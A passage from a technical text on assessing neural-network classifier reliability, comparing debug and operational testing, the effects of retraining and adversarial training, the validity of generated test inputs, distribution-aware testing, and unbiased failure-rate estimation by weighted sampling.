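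The debug tester finds about 600 times as many regions as the operational tester, who finds 0.64 on average, but operational testing reduces θ about 45 times as much. Debug testing's average reduction of 1.4% overstates what its repairs usually achieve, because more than two thirds of it comes from the 1% chance of finding the large region. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the debug tester misses that region, and repairing about 393 others lowers θ by about 0.4%.

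Operational testing has an uneven result too. In 37% of campaigns it misses the large region and usually finds nothing at all.

The gap depends on how rarely the search detects the large region. If its detection rate there were also 5 × 10⁻⁴, debug testing would find that region in 39% of campaigns and reduce θ by 39%, compared with 63% for operational testing. A much lower rate is plausible for searches inside a norm ball, since a change of 0.03 in each pixel can't put a branch in front of a sign.

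### When debug testing delivers better reliability

The same paper by Frankl and colleagues contains a case in which debug testing does better. The program has 20 failure regions. The largest has a failure rate of 10⁻³, and the other 19 have rates of 10⁻⁴ each. The debug tester divides the inputs into 20 groups, each containing one of the regions, and draws the same number of tests from every group. The probability that a test hits its group's failure region is 0.05 in the group with the largest region and 10⁻⁵ in each of the others.

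With 400 tests, each group gets 20. Debug testing misses the large region with probability 0.95^20 = 0.36, compared with 0.999^400 = 0.67 for operational testing. Expected θ falls from 0.0029 to 0.00226 after debug testing and to 0.00250 after operational testing. But operational testing is more likely to find a failure, with a probability of 0.69 compared with 0.64. Choosing the method more likely to find a failure would again be wrong, this time because it would favor operational testing.

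The advantage disappears after about 1,318 tests, when both methods have an expected θ of 0.00193. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced expected θ to 0.0007, while debug testing remains at 0.0019 because it has found almost none of the 19 smaller regions. Frankl and colleagues admit that the case looks contrived and the difference is small. They could not find a simpler example with a large difference in this direction.

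In general, debug testing delivers better expected reliability after T tests if

Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T < Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^T

This always holds if d_i exceeds q_i for every region, which Frankl and colleagues call a very strong assumption. If d_i exceeds q_i for some regions only, the answer depends on T. For a single test, the condition simplifies to

Σ q_i d_i > Σ q_i²

so a high detection rate counts for little unless the region also has a high failure rate. In the 1,000-region example, the left side is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and the right side about 10⁻⁶, which means that the first operational test brings a gain about 67 times as large. After very many tests, the region that is hardest to find decides the matter. The lowest detection rate in that example is 10⁻⁵ and the lowest failure rate is 10⁻⁸, so debug testing eventually overtakes operational testing, after about 461,000 tests.

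These comparisons give both testers the same number of tests, but one kind of test may take more effort than the other. For one region with small q and d, Frankl and colleagues show that debug testing does better if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests. This favours adversarial search, which can run more tests for the same effort because it reuses the seeds' labels, while operational testing needs new ones. In the 1,000-region example, 100,000 debug tests would have the same chance of finding the large region as 1,000 operational tests. The debug tests would take 28 hours at about one second each, roughly the time DeepXplore took to find each of its failing inputs, and would also find practically all the small regions.

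Even if each test takes little compute, the search will not find failures in a region it cannot reach. The detection rate d for that region is zero, so the probability of missing it, (1 − d)^T, stays at 1 however long the search runs.

A tester who can influence the detection rates can also use the model to decide which regions to target. Frankl and colleagues hold the sum of the detection rates fixed and look for the best way to divide it among the regions. The best division never gives a region a higher detection rate than another region with a higher failure rate. With only one test, the whole sum should go to the region with the highest failure rate, and as the number of tests grows, the best division approaches equal shares. They rank failures only by frequency, not by harm. They also note that when all remaining failures are very rare, operational testing will hardly ever find one,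 so debug testing offers the only real chance of improvement.

### The chance of meeting a reliability target

An expected value is an average over many possible test campaigns, but an assessor usually has to decide whether one particular system meets a requirement. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one failure region at q = 0.01 and five at q = 0.001, so θ starts at 0.015. The tester can run six tests and must reduce θ to 0.01 or less, which requires finding either the large region or all five small ones.

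The debug tester draws one test from each of six groups, with a 50% chance of hitting each of the five small regions and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. Debug testing has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for operational testing. It also leaves a slightly lower failure probability on average (0.0124 versus 0.0144). However, its chance of meeting the requirement is only 4.1%, versus 5.8% for operational testing, because it is unlikely to find all five small regions and has only one try at the large region, while the operational tester has six.

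Debug testing can do far better if the tester's knowledge is perfect. If each test in a small region's group is certain to find that region, the program always meets the requirement. If each test has a 70% chance of finding it, which is still far higher than the regions' failure rates, the chance that the program meets the requirement falls to 18%.

Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extend the model from one program to a population of similar programs. Testers choose a method before they know which failure regions their program contains, so the model gives each possible region a probability of being present. One example has ten possible large regions, each with a failure rate of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being present, and twenty possible small regions, each with a failure rate of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being present.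 The debug tester detects every region at the same rate, 0.000135.

The average θ starts at 0.00236. Debug testing is slightly more likely to cause a failure on the first test, but the first operational test reduces average θ by 0.17%, compared with 0.0135% for the first debug test. The two averages are equal after 16,384 tests, at 0.000259. By then, operational testing has removed the large regions from practically every program, while about 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain at least one. After twice as many tests, the average for debug testing is between one-seventh and one-sixth of the average for operational testing, but 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region. An assessor cannot tell from a debug-tested program's list of repaired failures whether the program still contains one.

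Pizza and Strigini assumed equal detection rates to keep the mathematics manageable, and do not claim that they are typical. A search that favoured large regions would leave fewer bad programs. Their result supports only the conclusion that the average can improve while a group of programs barely improves.

### Whether retraining removes one region at a time

All these calculations assume that a repair removes one region and adds no failures. This is often untrue even in conventional software. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to repair something else. But a programmer can change a few lines and leave the rest of the program alone. The usual repair for a neural network is to retrain it with the failing inputs added to its training data, which changes parameters that the network uses for every input.

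When Zhang and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on one cluster of failures, they removed only part of that failure region but also removed parts of others. A reliability model that assumes retraining removes the whole targeted region and nothing else therefore overstates the benefit within that region and ignores the benefit elsewhere.

Retraining can also break what worked. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. An input that changes from wrong to right is a positive flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of inputs checked. The definitions imply that

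new error rate = old error rate + negative flip rate − positive flip rate

In the motorway fleet's table, repairing the network's errors on signs with stickers lowered θ from 0.020 to 0.019. Suppose the retrained network reads all of those signs but misreads one in 700 clean daytime signs that it used to read correctly. Clean daytime signs make up 0.7 of the fleet's inputs, so the new errors add 0.7 / 700 = 0.001 and return θ to 0.020, although the tester's report would still list 500 repaired failures.

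Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, explain why an updated network can make fewer errors in total but still make some that the old network did not (negative flips). Training minimises the average loss over all examples and does not constrain the result for any particular one.

They show that robustness can regress in the same way. In a robustness negative flip, an attack on the old network finds no failure in the norm ball around an image, but an attack on the new network does. They measure this by running the attack anew on each network. Their experiments with image classifiers found both kinds of flip, even when the new network had higher accuracy and robustness overall. Adversarial tests that the old network passed are therefore weak evidence about its replacement.

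The proposed remedy adds a penalty to adversarial training when the new network behaves differently from the old one on inputs where the old one resisted attack. This produced fewer flips of both kinds than other methods did, but did not eliminate them.

Retraining the same type of network can also cause such regressions. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures the negative flip rate of a network retrained on more data, as happens when a tester adds labelled failures to the training set. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases the flips include inputs that the old network classified with high confidence. Checking only borderline cases after retraining could miss these flips.

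To include this in the model, one adds a term r for the probability that an input in use causes a failure that the repairs created:

E(θ) after debug testing and repair = Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T + r

In the 1,000-region example, debug testing lowers expected θ by 0.000014, so repairs that create one new error in every 72,000 inputs would cancel the gain. Operational testing lowers it by 0.00063, so its repairs would have to create one new error in every 1,600 inputs to do the same. Repairs of many rare failures must therefore create far fewer new errors than repairs of a few frequent ones to produce a net gain.

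The published negative flip rates cannot simply replace r, because they give every image in a test set equal weight, whereas r depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use.

### The cost of adversarial training in ordinary accuracy

One way to retrain is adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues used to make networks robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy networks lose on unaltered images when trained this way. It compares 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, with networks trained in the ordinary way.

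The table includes only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture. L2 is the straight-line distance between two images, and the number after each measure of distance is the radius of the norm ball. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Data set and norm ball | Networks | Average change in accuracy on unaltered images |
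|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

The median ordinary network in the first row gets 96% of the images right. If adversarial training lowers its accuracy by 7.9 points, its error rate triples from 4% to about 12%. Bunzel also added networks that only approximately matched their ordinary counterparts, bringing the total to 184. Only two of these 184 did better than their counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. The baselines come from published results, so differences in training other than the adversarial examples may account for part of the gap.

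Robust networks have improved considerably. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% accuracy under their own attacks. The most robust CIFAR10 network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. But it classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

Whether 5.9 points is a price worth paying depends on the operational profile. Let a be the share of inputs in use that are as damaging as the attack's worst cases, and assume that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong, which is the assumption most favourable to adversarial training. The robust network then has the lower error rate if

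75.28 × a > 5.9 × (1 − a)

which holds when a exceeds about 7%. An operator whose cameras supply such images once in a million has no reason to accept the loss on grounds of reliability. An operator who expects attacks may still accept it.

Strengthening the attack during training can worsen the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports this for ReBAT, an existing adversarial training method, on CIFAR10. Allowing larger changes to the images during part of the training cut accuracy on unaltered images from 82.09% to 77.57%. Accuracy under a weaker attack, PGD with 20 steps, rose from 55.77% to 56.79%, but accuracy under the strongest attack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. Measured against the strongest attack, the change would raise overall accuracy only if at least about 96% of inputs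 in use were worst cases.

Researchers disagree about why making a network more robust reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict for some distributions of data, so no training method could fully achieve both. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the conflict to features that help a network predict the right class but change under tiny perturbations. A network that learns to ignore these features loses information that is useful on ordinary inputs. The 2026 paper still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, although training on additional unlabelled data and giving more weight to misclassified examples have reduced it.

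Both explanations allow for repairs that do not reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, retraining on selected inputs could raise accuracy. The accuracy losses above come from training against the worst point in every norm ball, whether or not that point would ever occur in use. Zhao and colleagues propose retraining on failures that are likely in operation and accounting for the operational profile during retraining, which they say existing adversarial training methods do not do.

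## Valid, natural and operationally likely test inputs

To retrain a network on failures that are likely in operation, a tester has to pick them out from everything the search program produces. Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting good test inputs from bad ones, but most of these check something other than how often an input occurs. It helps to keep four properties apart:

- A valid input has a correct label among the classes of the task.
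- A natural input looks real to a person.
- An in-distribution input resembles the data on which the developers trained the network.
- An operationally likely input belongs to a kind that occurs relatively often in use.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, but the classifier will still return an animal, whereas a square-root function in ordinary software can reject a negative number. They also distinguish validity from realism, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unreal but still be recognisable as a dog.

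Only operational likelihood depends on the operational profile, Q(x). A valid and natural input can still be very rare in operation, and inputs that lack one of those properties can occur every day.

### Three hard cases

| Input | Valid | Natural | In-distribution | Operationally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned lorry on a motorway | yes | yes | probably not | no |
| Stop sign with one exact pattern of faint pixel noise | yes | yes | depends on the detector | no |
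| Striped frame from a failing camera | yes, if a person can still read it | no | probably not | yes, in a fleet with such cameras |

A photograph of an overturned lorry is a natural input because it looks entirely real. But few drivers will see such a lorry on a given day, so a network's failure on this input adds very little to θ.

The noise pattern is a less obvious case because, although no camera is likely to record it exactly again, the same is true of the unaltered photograph. Even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so a digit in a very common style has practically no chance of recurring pixel for pixel. It therefore makes little sense to ask how probable a single image is, which is another reason to group inputs into types, as in the traffic-sign table. A failure on most noisy photographs of stop signs may matter a great deal for reliability, unlike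 one that requires an exact pattern, which hardly matters.

Suppose a loose connector in one camera in 200 adds faint coloured stripes to every frame. A person can still read the signs, but the frames look wrong. Striped frames would then make up 0.5% of the motorway fleet's inputs, five times the share of signs with stickers. If the network misreads all of them, they add almost 0.005 to θ. Riccio and Tonella argue that corrupted pixels seldom occur in the real world unless the camera malfunctions, as it does here.

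Zhao and colleagues say that operational adversarial examples are always natural, while natural ones need not be operational. The lorry supports the second part of this claim. The striped frames contradict the first part if "natural" means that an image looks real. If the frames instead count as natural because a real camera produced them, then everything that occurs in use is natural by definition, and a tester can no longer measure naturalness from an image's appearance, which Zhao and colleagues' method needs to do.

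### How many generated tests are valid or in-distribution

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected in *Cats are not fish* that testing tools found thousands of errors without distinguishing defects in a network from outliers its training had never prepared it for. They tested the effect of accounting for the training data's distribution in 451 experimental configurations, with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Accounting for it in both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it.

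Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how many generated tests are outliers. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A VAE reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. Dola and colleagues trained one on the same data as the networks under test, then chose the threshold of reconstruction quality that best separated those data from unrelated images, such as images of clothing when the training data were handwritten digits. They call every test below the threshold "invalid", but the threshold detects only whether a test is out of distribution.

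They applied this check to three generators: DeepXplore, the fuzzer DLFuzz, and DeepConcolic, which combines actual runs of the network with symbolic analysis. Four of the eight networks classified MNIST digits, and four classified photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. On average, 42% of the tests were out of distribution. All of DeepConcolic's tests were out of distribution, although that tool started from a single seed. On the digits, more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests were out of distribution when it covered part of the image, compared with less than 1% when it added small patches.

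These numbers also depend on the detector. The VAE classified at most 46% of DLFuzz's digit tests as out of distribution for any network, but PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected all of them. The 42% therefore applies to these generators under this VAE and could be quite different under another detector.

Out-of-distribution tests also distort coverage. In 72% of Dola and colleagues' comparisons, these tests covered at least as much of the network as the in-distribution tests. For one digit classifier, adding them raised neuron coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore be collecting out-of-distribution inputs.

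Riccio and Tonella used people as well as detectors to judge whether images were valid. Five generators each produced 100 failing images for digits and 100 for house numbers, and four of them each produced 20 for ImageNet. Every seed showed a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two workers, from a total of 220 recruited on a crowdsourcing platform, classified each image or answered that it did not belong to the task. The table gives the share of images that people judged valid, followed by the share of valid images that kept the seed's label. It excludes images on which the two workers disagreed, which made up between 24% and 32% of those for house numbers.

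| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The compressed form of the image | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image-generating network | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

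Most of the images were valid, but many had changed class. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. The tools count a failure whenever the network's prediction differs from the seed's label, so if the search has turned a 5 into a 1 and the network correctly classifies it as a 1, the tool records an error. Of the 100 failures that Sinvad reported on house numbers, the two workers agreed on 74. They judged 67 of those valid, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. The seeds for each task all came from one class, so other classes might give different figures.

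The detectors accepted 84% of the images overall and agreed with people 78% of the time. Some of the disagreements show that valid images can be out of distribution and that invalid images can be in distribution. People could read all 99 digits from DLFuzz, but Dola and colleagues' detector accepted only 40 because DLFuzz had put faint noise on the black background. A second detector accepted all 99. On ImageNet, both detectors accepted every image from Sinvad, but people rejected 40% of the images on which they agreed with one another, some of which were incoherent patchworks of familiar textures.

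Dola and colleagues then built the detector into the search. They added the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore increases and kept only failing inputs that scored above the threshold. This produced 5.6 times as many in-distribution tests for the digits and 1.6 times as many for the house numbers.

Whether such a filter improves the reliability estimate depends on how well the training data match the inputs encountered in use. Suppose the developers of the traffic-sign classifier had collected no images of signs half hidden by branches. The detector would probably reject such images, and the filter would then discard the inputs that cause almost all of the motorway fleet's failures.

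Dola and colleagues suggest a design that would avoid part of this problem, in which the same detector also screens inputs in operation and returns an error for outliers. Those inputs would never reach the network, so there is less reason to test it on them. But the vehicle still gets no reading from a sign the detector rejects. If a missing reading counts as a failure, θ should include these rejections too.

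### The five-step loop

Zhao and colleagues define an operational adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in future operation, without setting a numerical threshold. They want to find as many of these as possible on a limited budget, so they propose a loop that combines sampling from the operational profile with a gradient search:

1. Learn the operational profile and build a data set that follows it. Simulation and artificial variation of recorded data could speed this up.
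2. Choose seeds that are both common in use and likely to have failures nearby.
3. Search around each seed, using the gradient of the loss to find failures and a measure of naturalness to keep them realistic.
4. Retrain the network on the failures found, taking the operational profile into account.
5. Assess the reliability of the retrained network. If it is too low, adjust the choice of seeds and the search, and return to step 2.

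A tester may be able to estimate how often a kind of image occurs, such as wet signs at dusk, but not how often each variation within that kind occurs. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the measure of naturalness in step 3 to approximate how often each variation occurs.

This arrangement could handle the failing camera if the operational data set includes striped frames. The search will keep the stripes if it starts from a striped frame and measures naturalness by similarity to that seed, but it will remove them if it compares every image with clean photographs.

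The paper is a proposal without experiments, published in 2021 in the fast-abstract track of DSN, a conference on dependable systems. It leaves the tool, its evaluation and the comparison with existing methods to future work, so it does not show that the loop reaches a given reliability with fewer tests than other methods.

### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

Several of the same researchers later built a method that covers both seed selection and search. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) splits the distribution of images into two levels. The global level describes how common a combination of features is, such as the shape and slant of a digit. The local level describes how the pixels vary when those features stay the same.

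For the global level, they compress every training image with a VAE into between 4 and 32 numbers, which give its position in what they call the latent space. The VAE returns a centre μ_i and a width σ_i for image i. They place a bell curve K of that width on each centre and average the curves over all n images:

density at z ≈ (1/n) Σ K(z − μ_i), with width σ_i for image i

In an invented example with one number per image, three training images lie at 0, 0.2 and 3, each with a width of 0.5. The density is about 0.52 at 0.1 (between the two neighbouring images), 0.27 at 3 (the isolated image) and 0.015 at 1.5 (far from all three images). A new image that the VAE places near 0.1 counts as common.

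To choose seeds, Huang and colleagues multiply this density by a score that predicts how vulnerable the network is around the image, then take the images with the highest products. They predict vulnerability because measuring it directly would use up the tests they are trying to save. They considered two indicators that take little computation. One is the size of the loss gradient at the image. The other is the distance between the network's output for the image and its closest output for an image with a different label, where a smaller distance indicates greater vulnerability. Across five data sets, the indicators' correlations with measured local robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 in absolute value. The main experiments used the distance between outputs.

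If the score were exactly the probability of failure near the seed, and the density were exactly the probability that an input in use falls in that region, their product would be the region's contribution to θ. The method would then start with the regions that matter most for reliability.

The search around a seed stays inside an L∞ norm ball. Huang and colleagues base its radius r on the observation that images with different true labels are at least some minimum distance apart in real data sets. If r is at most half that distance, an altered image should keep its seed's label, which addresses the problem that Riccio and Tonella found. Huang and colleagues used radii from 0.03 to 0.1.

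Inside the ball they use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images and improves it by selection, mixing and random change. It uses two measures of fitness:

F₁ = (highest probability that the network gives to a wrong class) − (probability of the correct class)

F₂ = F₁ + α · (visual similarity to the seed)

If the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.40 and "speed limit 50" a probability of 0.55, F₁ is 0.15, and a positive value means a failure. The algorithm starts with 1,000 randomly altered copies of the seed. It selects parents by F₁ while most images pass, then switches to F₂ once most fail, to make the changes in the failing images less visible. It exchanges half the pixels between pairs of parents, changes some pixels at random and repeats this for up to 500 rounds. Using F₂ throughout worked badly when α was large, because the images became similar to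 the seed but none of them failed.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CelebA (celebrity faces), training ten networks for each. The seeds the method chose had 3.5 to 12 times the average density of random seeds. Seeds chosen by distance-based surprise had 0.3 to 0.55 times that density, which supports the earlier point that ranking by surprise favours uncommon inputs.

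On four of the data sets, both the new method and PGD found a failure around nearly every seed. On the digits, the new method succeeded for 68% of its seeds and PGD for 42% of random seeds. Most of that advantage came from the choice of seeds. PGD succeeded for 79% of the new method's seeds, and the genetic algorithm succeeded for 21% of random seeds.

Huang and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm made subtler changes than PGD. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. On the same CIFAR10 seeds, the distance between seeds and failures was 66 for the genetic algorithm and 99 for PGD. But the genetic algorithm took about 73 times as long on CIFAR10 and about 6,600 times as long on the digits, so a tester with limited computing time could run PGD on far more seeds.

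They also compared the method with Dola and colleagues' search and with a search that changes only the VAE's compressed numbers. Only 22.5% of the failures from Dola and colleagues' search on the digits, and 11.3% on the house numbers, were in-distribution, compared with at least 98.5% for the other two methods. These figures presumably include failures that Dola and colleagues' filter would discard. Both rival searches produced inputs further from the seeds, at roughly 6 to 27 times the radius r, so some of the inputs counted as failures may belong to a different class from their seeds.

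To retrain the networks, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 images from their fitted density, searched for failures around them with each method, and trained further on the original data plus these failures. The table gives the results with 5,000 failures. "Adversarial accuracy" is the share of a new set of adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly. It is zero before retraining because the set contains only examples that the original networks got wrong.

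| Source of the failures | Digits: ordinary accuracy | Digits: adversarial accuracy | House numbers: ordinary accuracy | House numbers: adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 97.1% | 84.1% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Neuron coverage | 98.8% | 48.9% | 85.7% | 38.6% |
| Dola and colleagues' search | 97.9% | 45.7% | 80.2% | 16.2% |
| Search in compressed form | 97.4% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 20.6% |
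| Hierarchical method | 98.4% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |

The hierarchical method gives the highest adversarial accuracy on both data sets, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The adversarial examples used for scoring follow the method's own model of which inputs are likely. They also lie close to the same 10,000 images as the failures used for retraining, so the scores don't measure how well the improvement carries over to other images.

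The loss of accuracy on unaltered images can also outweigh the gain from retraining. On the house numbers, the error rate on these images rose from 5.1% to 11.3% after retraining with 5,000 failures, and to 19.4% with 50,000. By the calculation used for robust networks, retraining with 5,000 failures lowers the overall error rate on the house numbers only if more than about 6.7% of inputs in use are as damaging as these adversarial examples. For the digits, the threshold is about 0.3%. Nobody measured this share for either task, so the results do not establish that retraining improved delivered reliability.

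### A profile of the data set or of use

Huang and colleagues fit their density to the training data and explicitly assume that future inputs will follow the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the operational profile may not match existing data and can change after deployment. Developers often use balanced training sets, and a mismatch between the two distributions can then reverse the order in which the method tests regions.

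The table applies the product rule to the five types of traffic sign, using invented vulnerability scores. It sets each type's density equal to its share, first in the motorway fleet and then in a training set with equal numbers of each type.

| Type of input | Vulnerability | Share in use | Product | Share in training set | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign by day | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
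| Clean sign by night | 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Wet or dirty sign | 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| Sign half hidden by branches | 0.90 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Sign with a pattern of stickers | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

Half-hidden signs rank first and stickers last when the ranking uses each type's share of inputs in operation, but stickers rank first when it uses shares from the training set. The method would then start by testing the type that matters least to this fleet, which accounts for only one input in a thousand. Huang and colleagues could not have detected such an error in their experiments, because they drew the images for their final robustness scores from the same fitted density.

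A tester could fit the same density to inputs recorded in operation instead of to training data. It would then estimate a profile of use, at least for the features that the VAE preserves. The recordings would have to be recent and come from the fleet's faulty cameras as well as its good ones.

Recorded inputs would not solve the problem at the local level, where visual similarity to the seed is used instead of frequency. Similarity is a poor guide to frequency when large changes are common, as with rain or fading light, and most of these changes fall outside the norm ball anyway. As with PGD, finding one failure in the ball does not show how many of the neighbouring images fail.

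Choosing the highest-scoring seeds also leaves the rest of the input space untested. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) says that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

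## Estimating the failure rate by sampling from use

To test a neural network operationally, a tester can record inputs while the system is in use and label a random sample of them. The tester does not have to write down the operational profile, because inputs that are common in use will also be common in the recording.

Suppose the recording contains N inputs and the tester labels n of them. Let y_i be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if it gets it right. The estimate of the failure probability is the share of failures in the sample:

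θ̂ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_n) / n

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the tester might have drawn equals the failure rate of the whole recording. A single sample will usually be off by some amount. If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ) / n

and its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of the miss. For the motorway fleet, where θ is 2%, a sample of 200 signs has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the tester could easily report 1% or 3%. With 10,000 signs it falls to 0.14 points. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many labels.

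Estimating the rate of rare failures takes much larger samples. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of θ takes about 100/θ labels, which is 5,000 for this fleet and a million for a network with θ = 0.0001. Small samples often contain no failures. When Guerriero and colleagues tested a digit classifier with an accuracy of 99.05%, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors, so the estimated accuracy from each of those 18 was 100%.

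The size of the recording matters much less. If the tester never picks the same input twice, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs in the recording and n is the number sampled. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) calculates this factor for samples of 200. It is 0.9995 for a pool of 415,416 inputs and 0.84 for a pool of 1,255.

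Labelling is usually the largest part of the work. Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to check a foreign supplier's tumour classifier on its own patients and scanners. The hospital can collect plenty of scans, but finding out whether a tumour is malignant may require a surgical biopsy. Asgari and colleagues, who study models that classify program code, note that checking a reported vulnerability may require a security analyst. Their computers took a median of about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs to compute scores that guide the choice of inputs, so it is worth using computing time to reduce the number of labels.

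### Favouring likely failures without bias

If a network is accurate, a random sample of inputs consists mostly of ones it gets right. A tester can find more failures by choosing suspicious inputs more often, and can still estimate θ without bias by weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose that 90% of inputs in use are easy and the network misreads 0.1% of them, while 10% are hard and it misreads 5% of those. Then

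θ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or 0.59%

A random sample of 1,000 inputs contains 5.9 failures on average, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.24 points. If the tester instead labels 500 inputs from each group, the expected number of failures is 0.5 among the easy inputs and 25 among the hard ones, 25.5 in total. The raw failure rate of 2.55% would be more than four times too high. The tester corrects this by multiplying each group's failure rate by the group's share of use:

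θ̂ = 0.9 × (easy failures / 500) + 0.1 × (hard failures / 500)

This estimate again averages 0.59%, with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 2,300 labels to be as precise.

The table shows what happens when the tester divides the same 1,000 labels differently.

| Easy inputs labelled | Hard inputs labelled | Expected failures | Standard error (points) |
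|---|---|---|---|
| about 900 (random sample) | about 100 (random sample) | 5.9 | 0.242 |
| 900 | 100 | 5.9 | 0.238 |
| 566 | 434 | 22.3 | 0.159 |
| 500 | 500 | 25.5 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 900 | 45.1 | 0.294 |

Labelling exactly 900 easy and 100 hard inputs is hardly more precise than random sampling, because differences between the two groups account for only 4% of the variance. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, which here means 566 easy and 434 hard inputs. Labelling 900 hard inputs finds the most failures but gives a worse estimate than a random sample. That leaves only 100 easy inputs, so a single failure among them adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate.

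The same correction works when every input has its own chance of selection. If π_i is the probability that input i ends up in the sample, the tester computes

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i, over the inputs in the sample

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each failure by the inverse of the chance that its input was labeled. In a recording of 100,000 inputs, 10,000 are hard, and the tester labels 500 hard inputs and 500 easy ones. A hard input has a 1 in 20 chance of being labeled and an easy input has a 1 in 180 chance, so their failures count as 20 and 180 respectively. If the labeled inputs include, on average, 25 failures on hard inputs and 0.5 on easy ones, the expected total is 25 × 20 + 0.5 × 180 = 590 failures, or 0.59% of the recording.

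This weighting works only if every input in use has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The tester needs to know that chance to compute the weight. If an input has no chance of selection, failures on it never enter the sum, and no weight on the other inputs can make up for them. The same condition applies to the recording. If the fleet recorded signs only in summer, snow-covered signs had no chance of selection, and the estimate does not cover them.

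The estimate can also be poor when some inputs have a very small chance of being selected. Asgari and colleagues selected inputs in proportion to DeepGini, a score that is close to zero when a network is nearly certain of its answer. A confident error is therefore rarely selected, and it gets an enormous weight when it is. On models that detect duplicated code, the median error of the estimated accuracy was 34.9 points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. The Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, reduced the median error to 6.3 points but introduced a small bias.

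### Why a search's failures cannot be reweighted

PGD and similar searches do not meet the condition. Suppose a search starts from a recorded photograph of a stop sign and ends at an altered image that the network misclassifies. To weight this failure, the tester would need the probability that the search produces exactly this image. The program does not calculate that probability, which depends on how often the tester picks each seed photograph and on every random starting point that leads to the same image.

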